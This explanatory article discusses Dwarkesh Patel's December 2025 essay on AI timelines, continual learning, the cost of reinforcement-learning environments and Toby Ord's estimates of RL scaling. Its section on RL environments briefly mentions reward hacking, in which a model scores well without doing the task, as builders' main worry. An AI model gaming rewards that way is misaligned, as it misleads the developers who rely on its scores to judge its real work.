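# Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 essay "Thoughts on AI progress"

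## The essay and the forecasts behind it

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about artificial intelligence, science and history. It is about timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing most office work unaided. In the subtitle Patel calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term", and the essay explains why he holds both views. He thought that the models of 2025 could not learn a job by doing it and that this would limit their usefulness for years, but that the consequences would be enormous once AI could learn this way.

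Patel acknowledges that he is not an AI researcher. His influence comes from his podcast's guests and listeners. TIME (2024), in its profile *Dwarkesh Patel*, named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI and called the podcast "vital listening" for those who work on the technology. He posted the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site on 2 December 2025 and an audio version of about twelve and a half minutes on 23 December. The audio leaves out two passages, one on the mistake of comparing models with the average human worker and one on diminishing returns when very many copies of a model learn from the same kind of work. In November 2026 he changed his forecast, writing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030.

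### How companies make a model, and what happens after release

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Developers first set these weights through pretraining. The program processes a passage from a book, web page or code and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model with broad knowledge of language and of what people write about. Researchers track progress in pretraining by the fall in the loss, which is the average error of the model's predictions.

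Everything developers do to the weights after this is called post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied at this stage. The technique that matters most for Patel's essay is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model makes many attempts at a problem, for example in mathematics or programming, an automatic checker marks each result right or wrong, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model did in the successful attempts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) points out that each attempt gives the model little information. It may have reasoned for hundreds of pages, but it receives only a single verdict at the end, which doesn't show which step led to the result.

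To use RLVR on office work, a developer needs a simulated workplace where the model can practise and a checker that marks the outcome. Together, these are called an RL environment. The task might be to run an errand in a web browser or build a financial model in a spreadsheet. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe these environments as central to how the leading labs now train their models.

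The model stops learning when the company releases it. Millions of people may use it every day without changing its weights, and it improves when the company trains and releases a new version. Patel was still describing this arrangement in August 2026, when he wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* about "a frozen set of weights" and AI agents that leave notes in text files for the next session.

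Models adapt while someone is using them. Patel gives the example of writing an essay with a model, passage by passage. Its first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a whole paragraph himself and shows it the result, after which its suggestions for the next paragraph are good. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the material in the current session while its weights stay the same. The adaptation is lost when the session ends, so the next essay begins with bad suggestions again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. A human editor who spent the same afternoon with Patel would still know something about his taste the next morning, and would know a great deal after six months. This lasting improvement from experience is called continual learning, and no model of 2025 had it in anything like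 the human form.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "continual learning" a little differently. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) define it as gaining new skills and knowledge without degrading a model's existing abilities, which they say remains a fundamental challenge. The definition mentions existing abilities because changing a model's weights to teach it one thing tends to damage others. Patel's standard is what a human employee can do, including noticing their own mistakes and picking up small efficiencies without being deliberately taught. A method could therefore meet the researchers' definition and still fall well short of his.

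### The essay of June 2025

The December essay revisits Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on 2 June 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Patel began with his own experience of spending perhaps a hundred hours or more trying to build small language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks, which are short, self-contained and involve only text. The score never rose because he had no way to give a model the kind of general feedback that had made his human editors good, and this bothered him more than the score itself.

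Patel uses the example of a music lesson to argue that writing better instructions can only help so much. A student tries the saxophone once, makes a mistake and leaves the room. The teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody will play well on a first attempt from reading these notes, however long they become. He grants that summaries work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text. Even there, he found that a coding agent would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary no longer included the reason for it.

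Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stalled completely, white-collar tasks should be automated within five years because they were valuable enough and data about them was easy enough to collect. Patel estimated that under such a stall less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models would do many subtasks passably but be unable to build up the context that makes somebody an employee. For example, he still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, though Claude 4 Opus could technically do it. The 25% figure is his judgement, and he does not support it with an analysis of individual occupations.

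He also named two dates at which he would take an even bet. The first was 2028, for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from end to end as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes hunting down receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the form. Bricken and Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas expected something like it by the end of 2026. Patel thought it would take longer for several reasons: an AI has to work for hours before anyone can check the result, no great store of recorded computer use exists to pretrain on, and even simple-looking ideas in AI have taken years to get working. He compared computer use in 2025 to language at the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and noted that four years separated GPT-2 from the far more capable GPT-4. (Strictly, that comparison gives 2029.)

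The second date was 2032, for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. His test case was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as deeply as a person would. He admitted that he saw no obvious way to fit such learning into current models. He based the date mostly on how much could change in seven years, since the first GPT had only just appeared seven years before he wrote. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but still "can't be my video editor".

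Besides giving the two dates, Patel argues that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year should drop steeply after 2030. He writes that "It's either this decade or bust," though he immediately softens "bust" to a lower probability per year. His reason is compute, the amount of calculation used in training. By his figure, the compute behind the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it about a thousandfold. He argues that limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that could be spent on training rule out such growth past 2030. Progress would then depend mainly on better algorithms, where he expected the easy discoveries to run out too.

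Patel's even odds of human-like learning by 2032 are consistent with this. He describes AGI timelines as lognormal, a distribution that rises to an early peak and then declines in a long tail, so the single most likely year comes before the median. The same shape explains how he could consider both a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 and a fairly normal world into the 2040s plausible.

These dates put Patel closer to the people he was arguing with than the essay's title suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, replied beneath the June essay that he roughly agreed about the taxes. His one serious disagreement was over learning on the job, which he gave even odds of AI achieving by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave about 2032 as his median for things "going crazy". Like Patel, he doubted that AI would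 automate most white-collar work if progress stalled. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel on the podcast about how much continual learning matters.

### The December thesis

Six months later, Patel wrote that models "keep getting more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", but become "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". "Short" here means AGI within a few years. Impressiveness shows in exams, benchmarks and demonstrations. Usefulness is the ability to do work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do, and Patel uses the labs' revenue as a rough measure of it. If he is right, forecasters who extrapolate from test scores will expect useful models too early, while sceptics who point to how little offices have changed will miss how fast the scores are rising.

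In the December essay, Patel also defines AGI as AI "able to completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs". This is a demanding standard because it counts jobs rather than tasks. A model that could do 95% of the tasks within every job might not fully automate any of them, because each would still need a person for the rest. His forecast, the bullish half of the essay's subtitle, describes something more vivid than this definition. He expects billions of human-like minds on servers, able to copy themselves and merge what they have learned, "in the next decade or two", meaning by some point between 2035 and 2045.

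He supports the thesis with several loosely connected arguments. Labs would not spend so heavily on training models in individual skills if those models were about to learn on the job. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task they do. Firms have been slow to adopt AI because the models lack abilities, not because of the usual lag in adopting new technology. It is reasonable to raise the standard for AGI when a model meets the old one and the economy barely changes. Nobody has published a trend for RLVR as dependable as the one for pretraining. Comparing models with the median worker overstates their value for now, since a few exceptional people produce so much of the value in knowledge work. After AGI, he expects most further improvement to come from copies of models learning in their jobs and pooling the results. He expects this to happen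 gradually, without giving one lab a decisive lead.

### What changed between June and December

The December essay keeps the core of the June one. Patel still argues that continual learning is the missing capability and that timid managers don't explain slow adoption, and he still expects a clumsy early version of continual learning long before a good one. His argument from the labs' spending is new, and it draws on the conduct of the companies that know the models best. In June he had argued from the failure of his own tools, which left open the reply that a podcast host hadn't set them up properly. Greenblatt said almost exactly this, suggesting that fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve those particular tasks.

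His doubts about RLVR also broadened. In the June essay he asked whether reinforcement learning would work for computer use, where attempts are long and data is scarce. By December he questioned the expectation that more of it would bring steady gains anywhere. Pretraining follows a power law, so each further reduction in loss requires multiplying the compute, but the relationship is predictable across many orders of magnitude. He knew of no well-fitted public trend for RLVR, and he cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain the size of one GPT generation would need about a million times more RL compute. Ord pieced that figure together from a few published charts, so it is only a rough indication of how large the problem might be.

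The December essay makes a stronger claim about the limits of automation than the June essay, though Patel does not note the difference. In June he allowed that up to a quarter of white-collar employment might disappear even if AI progress stopped. In December he writes that a predefined set of skills is not enough to automate "even a single job". These claims can both be true if firms cut staff by giving the routine parts of many jobs to machines and the rest to fewer people, but he does not make that argument.

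Patel's dates moved later, as far as one can compare them. In the December essay, he expects some lab to release a first partial version of continual learning in 2026, and human-level continual learning to take "another 5 to 10 years", until about 2031 to 2036. His June forecast of 2032 falls near the early end of that range. For AGI, he now says "the next decade or two" without giving a probability, and he no longer says "this decade or bust". He pictures labs earning hundreds of billions of dollars in 2030, with knowledge work still not fully automated. If his June reasoning about compute holds, much of his new AGI range falls in years when he had expected the odds to be dropping. He does not say how he reconciles the two.

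Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 over the course of 2025, according to Wiblin, who in January 2026 quoted Patel's sentence about impressive and useful models. Opinion then moved back toward earlier dates so quickly that Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the January episode "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

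## Training skills in advance or learning them on the job

One of the RL environments that Barber and Denain describe is a working clone of Excel. A task in it might be to turn a sheet of raw sales data into a pivot table that summarizes revenue by region. The model can click on cells, open menus and type. It attempts the task many times, starting from an identical copy each time. After each attempt, a program called a grader scores the finished sheet by comparing it with a reference solution.

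The training algorithm then compares the attempts with each other. A common one, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the model succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts. The average is about 0.03, so each success counts for +0.97 and each failure for −0.03. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every step of the two successful attempts more likely, including steps that didn't help, and every step of the failures slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

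Specialised startups, older data-labelling firms such as Mercor and Surge, and the labs' own staff build environments. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field, a replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000 to write, and the lab then spends about $2,400 on compute to train a model on it. The builders worry most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

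Mercor, which sells this work, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the workforce shifted around 2024 from low-skilled crowdworkers to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. For his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel read the data firms' job advertisements and found openings for people to convert old documents into polished Word files. He compares a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice, with a model that makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

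### The dilemma

Patel finds all this hard to square with a belief that AGI is close. His argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* runs roughly as follows:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job, directing their own learning as people do, or they will not.
2. If they will, training them in one skill after another beforehand ("pre-baking") is pointless, because they could pick up those skills at work.
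3. If they will not, AGI is not near, because jobs depend on skills that nobody can train in beforehand.
4. So anyone who expects AGI within a few years should not be excited about the expansion of RLVR.

He also thinks the labs would not be paying to train their models in consultants' slide-making skills if they expected the models to learn such things unaided. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software rule by rule. Millidge took the need for so much expert data as a reason for slightly longer timelines.

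The first premise, read literally, covers every case, but the other two are weaker. A lab that expects on-the-job learning in three years can still make money until then from a model that uses spreadsheets well, and a lab that is unsure has reason to buy environments as insurance. Barber and Denain point out that the reported billion dollars is small compared with the cost of computing, since OpenAI's research compute for 2026 alone was projected at about $19 billion. Spending a billion dollars is as consistent with hedging as with pessimism about on-the-job learning.

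In a comment beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader defending the *AI 2027* scenario disputes the third premise. The reader describes a large group of AI agents that notice which skills they lack, build environments for those skills and train the next version of themselves. The group might need 1,000 times more data than a person to learn something, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it could still master a new job faster than a person. The reader makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. If this approach worked, AI could take over most jobs without any single model learning as a human does.

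### Laundry and macrophages

Patel sees this tension most clearly in robotics. A person can learn within hours to do useful work with a remote-controlled robot arm. The hardware must therefore be good enough, and the robot lacks a program that learns as quickly as its operator. Without one, companies go into a thousand homes to collect examples of dishwashing and laundry-folding. Patel answers the objection that the operator has had decades of practice with hands and objects by pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting all 16 earlier years of life as practice, he estimates that the teenager needs at least a thousand times less experience than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

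The example is good evidence that current programs learn slowly, but a program that learns slowly may still learn to fold laundry. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that his guest Ege Erdil expects robots to do simple physical tasks like this at roughly human speed in 2027. Erdil does not favor short timelines, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's argument depends on the thousands of household and factory tasks for which nobody has collected examples.

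He makes the same point about office and laboratory work with a story from a dinner. A biologist said that her work lately involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he objects that the laboratory would need one training pipeline for macrophages as they appear on its own slides, another for its next small task, and so on through the hundred or so judgements that fill a working day. None of these tasks is worth building a pipeline for. A new colleague would learn from a remark such as "that one's just debris" and apply it to the next slide.

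The scope of this argument depends on the price of a training pipeline. At 2025 prices, with engineers and experts building each one, Patel was surely right about the macrophages. But if a model could collect the slides, ask the biologist about the doubtful ones and train a classifier overnight, she might not care that the process looked nothing like human learning.

Another argument for training skills in advance is that it costs less, even if models could learn them later. A developer pays once and every copy of the model has the skill, whereas with on-the-job learning every firm would pay again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but replies that people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company, and that models have no robust way to learn that part. By June 2026 he gave the cost argument more weight. He wrote that the labs' revenue showed that training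 for common tasks was enormously valuable, and that labs could spread the cost over billions of sessions. He added that some jobs had been predictable enough to automate long before modern AI, which is hard to reconcile with his December claim that a predefined set of skills cannot automate "even a single job". He did not change his view of software engineering, and said he would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

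The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the June 2025 essay, that employers spend years and large sums training people, but almost nobody invests comparably in fitting a model to one role. He thinks holding back is sensible while general models improve so fast, but he expects the investment to become worthwhile before long, whether or not progress stalls.

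### Whether practice can teach a model to learn

Training models in enough different environments might itself give them the ability to learn on the job, which Patel says they lack. Pretraining on varied text gave models a broad grasp of language that nobody had programmed in, and training on varied tasks might similarly give them a general ability to work out unfamiliar jobs. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel describes this as the labs' big research bet. If it succeeds, the second premise of his dilemma fails, because pre-baking would be how models gained the ability to learn on the job.

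Researchers could settle the matter by training copies of one model on larger and larger sets of environments, using the same total compute for each. They would then freeze the weights and give each copy several tries at a kind of task that was not in its training. They would measure how much each copy improved from its first try to its last, since a good first try may only mean that the model had trained on something similar. The labs' bet implies that this improvement would keep growing with the variety of the training, while Patel would expect it to level off well short of a human's.

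Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran parts of this experiment in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row and was rewarded for its total number of wins, so it could benefit from using the first round to gather information. They then tested it on two unfamiliar games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. After the training, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, matched GPT-5.2 on these two games and did far better than it did with standard reinforcement learning. Larger models gained more from the training.

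*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) studies learning across a series of related tasks. In one of its games, the model must find a hidden number between 1 and 1,000 ten times. The answer is always either 137 or 793, so a player who notices this can guess instead of searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them among the strongest models by late 2026, sometimes failed to adapt even to patterns this simple, either because they never looked for a pattern or because they saw it but didn't act on it reliably. Training on whole series of tasks improved adaptation, including in environments that the researchers had held back from training. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a model trained to reflect on past attempts likewise helped with new types of task after only a few experiences.

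So training can teach a model to learn within a session, and the skill transfers at least between games. This is some evidence against Patel's view, but the sessions were much shorter than six months in an office. Lin and colleagues had to stop at three rounds per game because the whole history had to fit into about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also found that it worked to reward the model for its total wins over several attempts at the same game. A lab that buys thousands of unconnected tasks and scores each attempt separately may therefore be teaching its model much less about learning than the number of tasks suggests.

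Patel offers one piece of evidence that the skill won't extend to longer jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models may do worse on long contexts when developers train them on short ones. Patel infers that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. In November 2026 he said that how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game is a good general measure of progress, and that humans were still much quicker.

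### Notes, long contexts and memory

Patel distrusts text as a substitute for learning, and his June 2025 essay illustrates why with saxophone students who each get one attempt, guided by written notes from the students before them. A player improves by hearing the sound and adjusting, and most of those adjustments are never put into words. In June 2026 he made the same comparison to coding agents that write text files for themselves.

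Mowshowitz doubts that the comparison is fair to the model, because a teacher can restart a model from the same state as often as necessary and let it use millions of words of notes and any tools it builds. He is also confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. For essay-writing, he suggests that Patel save a collection of rewritten paragraphs and put them into every new session, if a few are enough to show the model his style. This seems right, since Patel himself says the model improves as soon as it sees his version. The remedy works less well where nobody knows which examples matter, because a saved collection contains only what somebody else has noticed, while Patel says his human editors became good by noticing small things for themselves.

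A long enough context might remove the need for selection. If an employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps the model could keep all six months in context. Patel responds by estimating how much memory a model uses per token, based on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. It has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 0.075 bits of storage per training token. For text in the current session, the model keeps a working record called the KV cache, which grows by 320 kilobytes, about 2.6 million bits, with every token. That is about 35 million times as much memory per token.

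At that rate, a session of about 440,000 tokens takes up as much memory as the whole model. An hour of video, which Patel counts as roughly a million tokens, takes 320 gigabytes. Language alone takes much less per hour. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, so 1,000 hours at work would come to two million words, or about 640 gigabytes at one token per word. That is a lot of memory for one worker but not absurd, and engineers already have ways to compress the cache. The factor of 35 million also compares storage, which is a poor measure of learning because the cache holds a detailed record of one session, while the weights hold what trillions of often repetitive tokens had in common.

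Patel knows about the compression methods and doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. He thinks people understand experience partly by compressing it, and points to savants who can recall tables of random numbers but struggle with abstractions. He concludes that lasting learning has to go into the weights, where it is again a problem that models need so much data.

### How large the gap in learning is

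Patel measures how much more data models need than people do by comparing a person, who takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, with a leading model, which trains on tens or hundreds of trillions. He calls the gap close to a millionfold, though his figures allow a ratio as low as about 50,000. Part of the gap might reflect what evolution built into the brain, but Patel argues that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to contain the equivalent of a trained model's weights.

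In a comment on the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Ryan Greenblatt accepted that AI learns on the job less well than people do, but saw the difference as one of degree. He suspected that people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and updating on it, much as reinforcement learning does. In his view, AI does this worse because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each experience. He thought both were improving. He also doubted that learning was the usual bottleneck. In 2025, models were failing at software tasks that take a person three hours, and he attributed this to confusion and poor agency, since three hours leave a person little time to learn a job.

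Patel later answered part of this. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study fitted a model's loss with the formula L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. Making the model bigger shrinks only the middle term. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data to reach the same loss. Patel rounds the saving to a factor of ten. Larger versions of the same design therefore cannot close a gap of many thousandfold.

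But the formula describes pretraining with one kind of algorithm, and Greenblatt was counting on better algorithms as well as smarter models. He also expected labs to automate AI research before they matched human sample efficiency, by spending heavily on compute and letting every copy of a model use what it had learned in one training run. On that view, it matters less whether the gap is one of degree, because a lab could automate AI research without closing most of the gap.

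### Tasks a model can grind

Because RLVR requires so much practice, Patel added a condition to his account of where it works. A computer must be able to check the result, and the task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Programming qualifies because a developer can give each of 1,000 agents an identical copy of the code with the same feature missing.

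It is easy to check whether an AI agent has completed a task in a web browser, such as shopping or filing taxes, but hard to let it practice the task many times. Amazon, for example, will not let 1,000 agents repeat the same checkout on its site. According to Barber and Denain, it has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping tool. Developers have to build imitations instead, and a lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many are too buggy to be useful. Patel thinks this helps explain why computer use improved so much more slowly than programming and mathematics. He also notes that models see little high-quality data of this kind in pretraining and that video fills up the context quickly, but nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

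Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that a long task like a tax return breaks down into short steps, such as clicking the right button, that are easy to check and practise. Patel's newer account is compatible with this, since he expects models to get much better at using computers once they can write faithful copies of applications for themselves.

Patel is more doubtful about winning a court case, running an election campaign or building a company. The result may take months or years, and no one can replay the same election 1,000 times to find out which decision won it. A model would have to learn from a few unrepeatable experiences or apply general skills learned from tasks it could practise repeatedly. He calls it an open empirical question whether RLVR generalises that far.

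### How much more compute RLVR would need

Even if the labs do have a large supply of grindable tasks, they might need a millionfold increase in training on them for a gain the size of one GPT generation. Patel takes this estimate from Toby Ord, whose *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. When the model used 100 times more compute to think about its answers, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%, which is roughly half the slope. At that slope, the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. This fits a later chart for o1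 and o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then related thinking time to GPT generations. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 increased pretraining compute about 100 times. Earlier studies suggested that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more compute when the model answers. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three, so matching the step takes about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

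Returns are this poor partly because reinforcement learning extracts so little information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculates that on the longest reasoning chains a model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The early gains were still cheap because labs had been spending so little on reinforcement learning that they could multiply it many times without adding much to the total bill. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

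Ord's final figure of a million is uncertain. OpenAI had removed the compute numbers from the o1 charts, the training curves cover a single mathematics competition, and the exchange rate between training and thinking time comes from other systems. The abstract of Ord's scholarly version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, includes only the 10,000-fold comparison. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data thin and cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope doubled, the six factors of ten would become three, reducing Ord's figure to a thousand.

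Ord inferred from his estimate that labs might get one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further gains from reinforcement learning (RL) required far more compute. Progress since then has counted against that gloomy forecast. Patel reported, when he changed his mind about timelines, that by November 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. Better algorithms, stronger pretraining and longer thinking may all have contributed, so we can't infer from this result how much improvement a given amount of RL compute now yields. The labs could work this out from their training curves, but they generally keep those confidential.

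## Why impressive models may still be of limited use

By November 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, but Patel still paid a person to edit his videos. Models may lack abilities that jobs require. Companies may be slow to adopt models that could already do the work. Or the tests that models do well on may have little in common with jobs. All of these can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

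If models lack necessary abilities, even an eager firm with plenty of time will fail to hand over whole jobs to them, and usefulness will rise mainly when better models come out. If the cause is instead diffusion lag, the time organisations take to adopt a technology that already works, an unchanged model would keep growing in value for years and early adopters would be far ahead of everyone else. If the tests are at fault, models should score much lower on real paid work than on exams. Testing models on real work also helps to check for diffusion lag, because slow adoption can't explain why a model fails when it has every tool and permission it needs.

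### The comparison with skilled immigrants

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel says that blaming AI's limited use on the slow spread of new technology is "cope", an excuse for models that can't do the work. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately and says AGI will be able to do the same. An immigrant engineer can join a firm, ask questions, learn how it runs and find useful work without her employer redesigning it around her.

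Patel thinks AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever its other copies had learned there. It would also avoid the risk of an expensive bad hire. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, a problem economists call a lemons market, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows. With AI, a firm that has vetted one copy of a model can start another. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel expects them to adopt equally able AI much faster.

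This argument is persuasive about AGI but applies less well to the models of 2025. An immigrant engineer arrives with all the abilities the job needs. A model with half of them may be worth a lot, but only after the firm has taken the time to rearrange the work so that people do the other half. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, but weak evidence that firms are already getting most of what current models can offer. Vetting also has a limit, because every copy of a model has the same faults, so any fault the firm misses will appear everywhere it uses the model.

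An agent can also be useful but too unreliable to work alone. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Someone who checks its work may still gain a lot from it, but the firm has to keep that person, and the checking uses up part of the saving. As Patel says, such an agent lacks an ability, but it isn't obviously the ability to learn on the job.

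*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also explains why a model that matches an ordinary worker may earn little money. Patel refers to "O-ring dynamics", named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one weak part can ruin the whole product, small differences in skill make large differences in value. He says the weakest workers add almost nothing to knowledge work, while Mark Zuckerberg values top AI researchers in the billions. People who compare models with the median worker will therefore overestimate what the models can earn. Once models match the best people, he expects the models' impact to become explosive.

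### Amodei's reply

Patel put his "cope" argument to Dario Amodei in February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that adoption was "fast, but not infinitely fast". He described two steep curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Any developer can set it up easily, but start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the purchase, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and somebody has to plan the introduction for 3,000 developers. Old software may also get in the way, and although the model can rewrite it, a person has to tell it to.

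This is evidence of a lag, since the same product reaches one kind of customer well before another. But Amodei was describing a delay of months, and he agreed that the models of the time weren't "basically at AGI". He said that if a data centre held the equivalent of a country of geniuses, everyone in Washington would know. He thought such an AI might bring in trillions of dollars in revenue within a year or two, though he allowed that it could take five. That uncertainty affected his spending, because data centres take a year or two to build. He calculated that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027 and then earned only $800 billion.

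Amodei also said that large firms were buying Claude Code much faster than they had bought plain access to Anthropic's models. A model that writes good code is of limited help to a programmer who must paste every file into a chat window, but far more useful in a tool that lets it open the files, run the program and read the errors. Some of the apparent limits of earlier models therefore came from the lack of such tools, and other professions may still not have an equivalent.

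Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code serves as a memory that any new agent can read. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if a model can learn from reading the code what a new engineer needs six months to learn, it doesn't need to learn on the job. He thought AI companies could earn trillions without solving continual learning. Whether he is right outside programming depends on how much of their know-how companies have written down. Patel still hired people to choose clips from transcripts, although he now rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for this task, up from the five he had given them for such tasks in June 2025.

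### Four orders of magnitude

Patel supports his case by comparing the labs' revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. In December 2025 he put the revenue "4 orders of magnitude" (10,000 times) lower, which overstates the gap. In February he put the wages of all human workers at $50 trillion, and one ten-thousandth of that is $5 billion. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic alone had begun 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), and OpenAI was then the larger company. Together they brought in at least $20 billion, so the gap was at most 2,500 times, closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

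The mistake did little harm to his argument, since a 1,000-fold gap would also need explaining. The speed at which the gap then closed is a bigger problem for his argument. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), which matches the first two quarters of the year. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the amended filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and its annualized revenue held at about $50 billion through November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

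| | Revenue per year | Gap to wages of $20 trillion | Gap to wages of $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone, start of 2026 | $10 billion | 2,000 times | 5,000 times |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $118 billion | 170 times | 420 times |
| Low end of Patel's forecast for 2030 | $200 billion | 100 times | 250 times |

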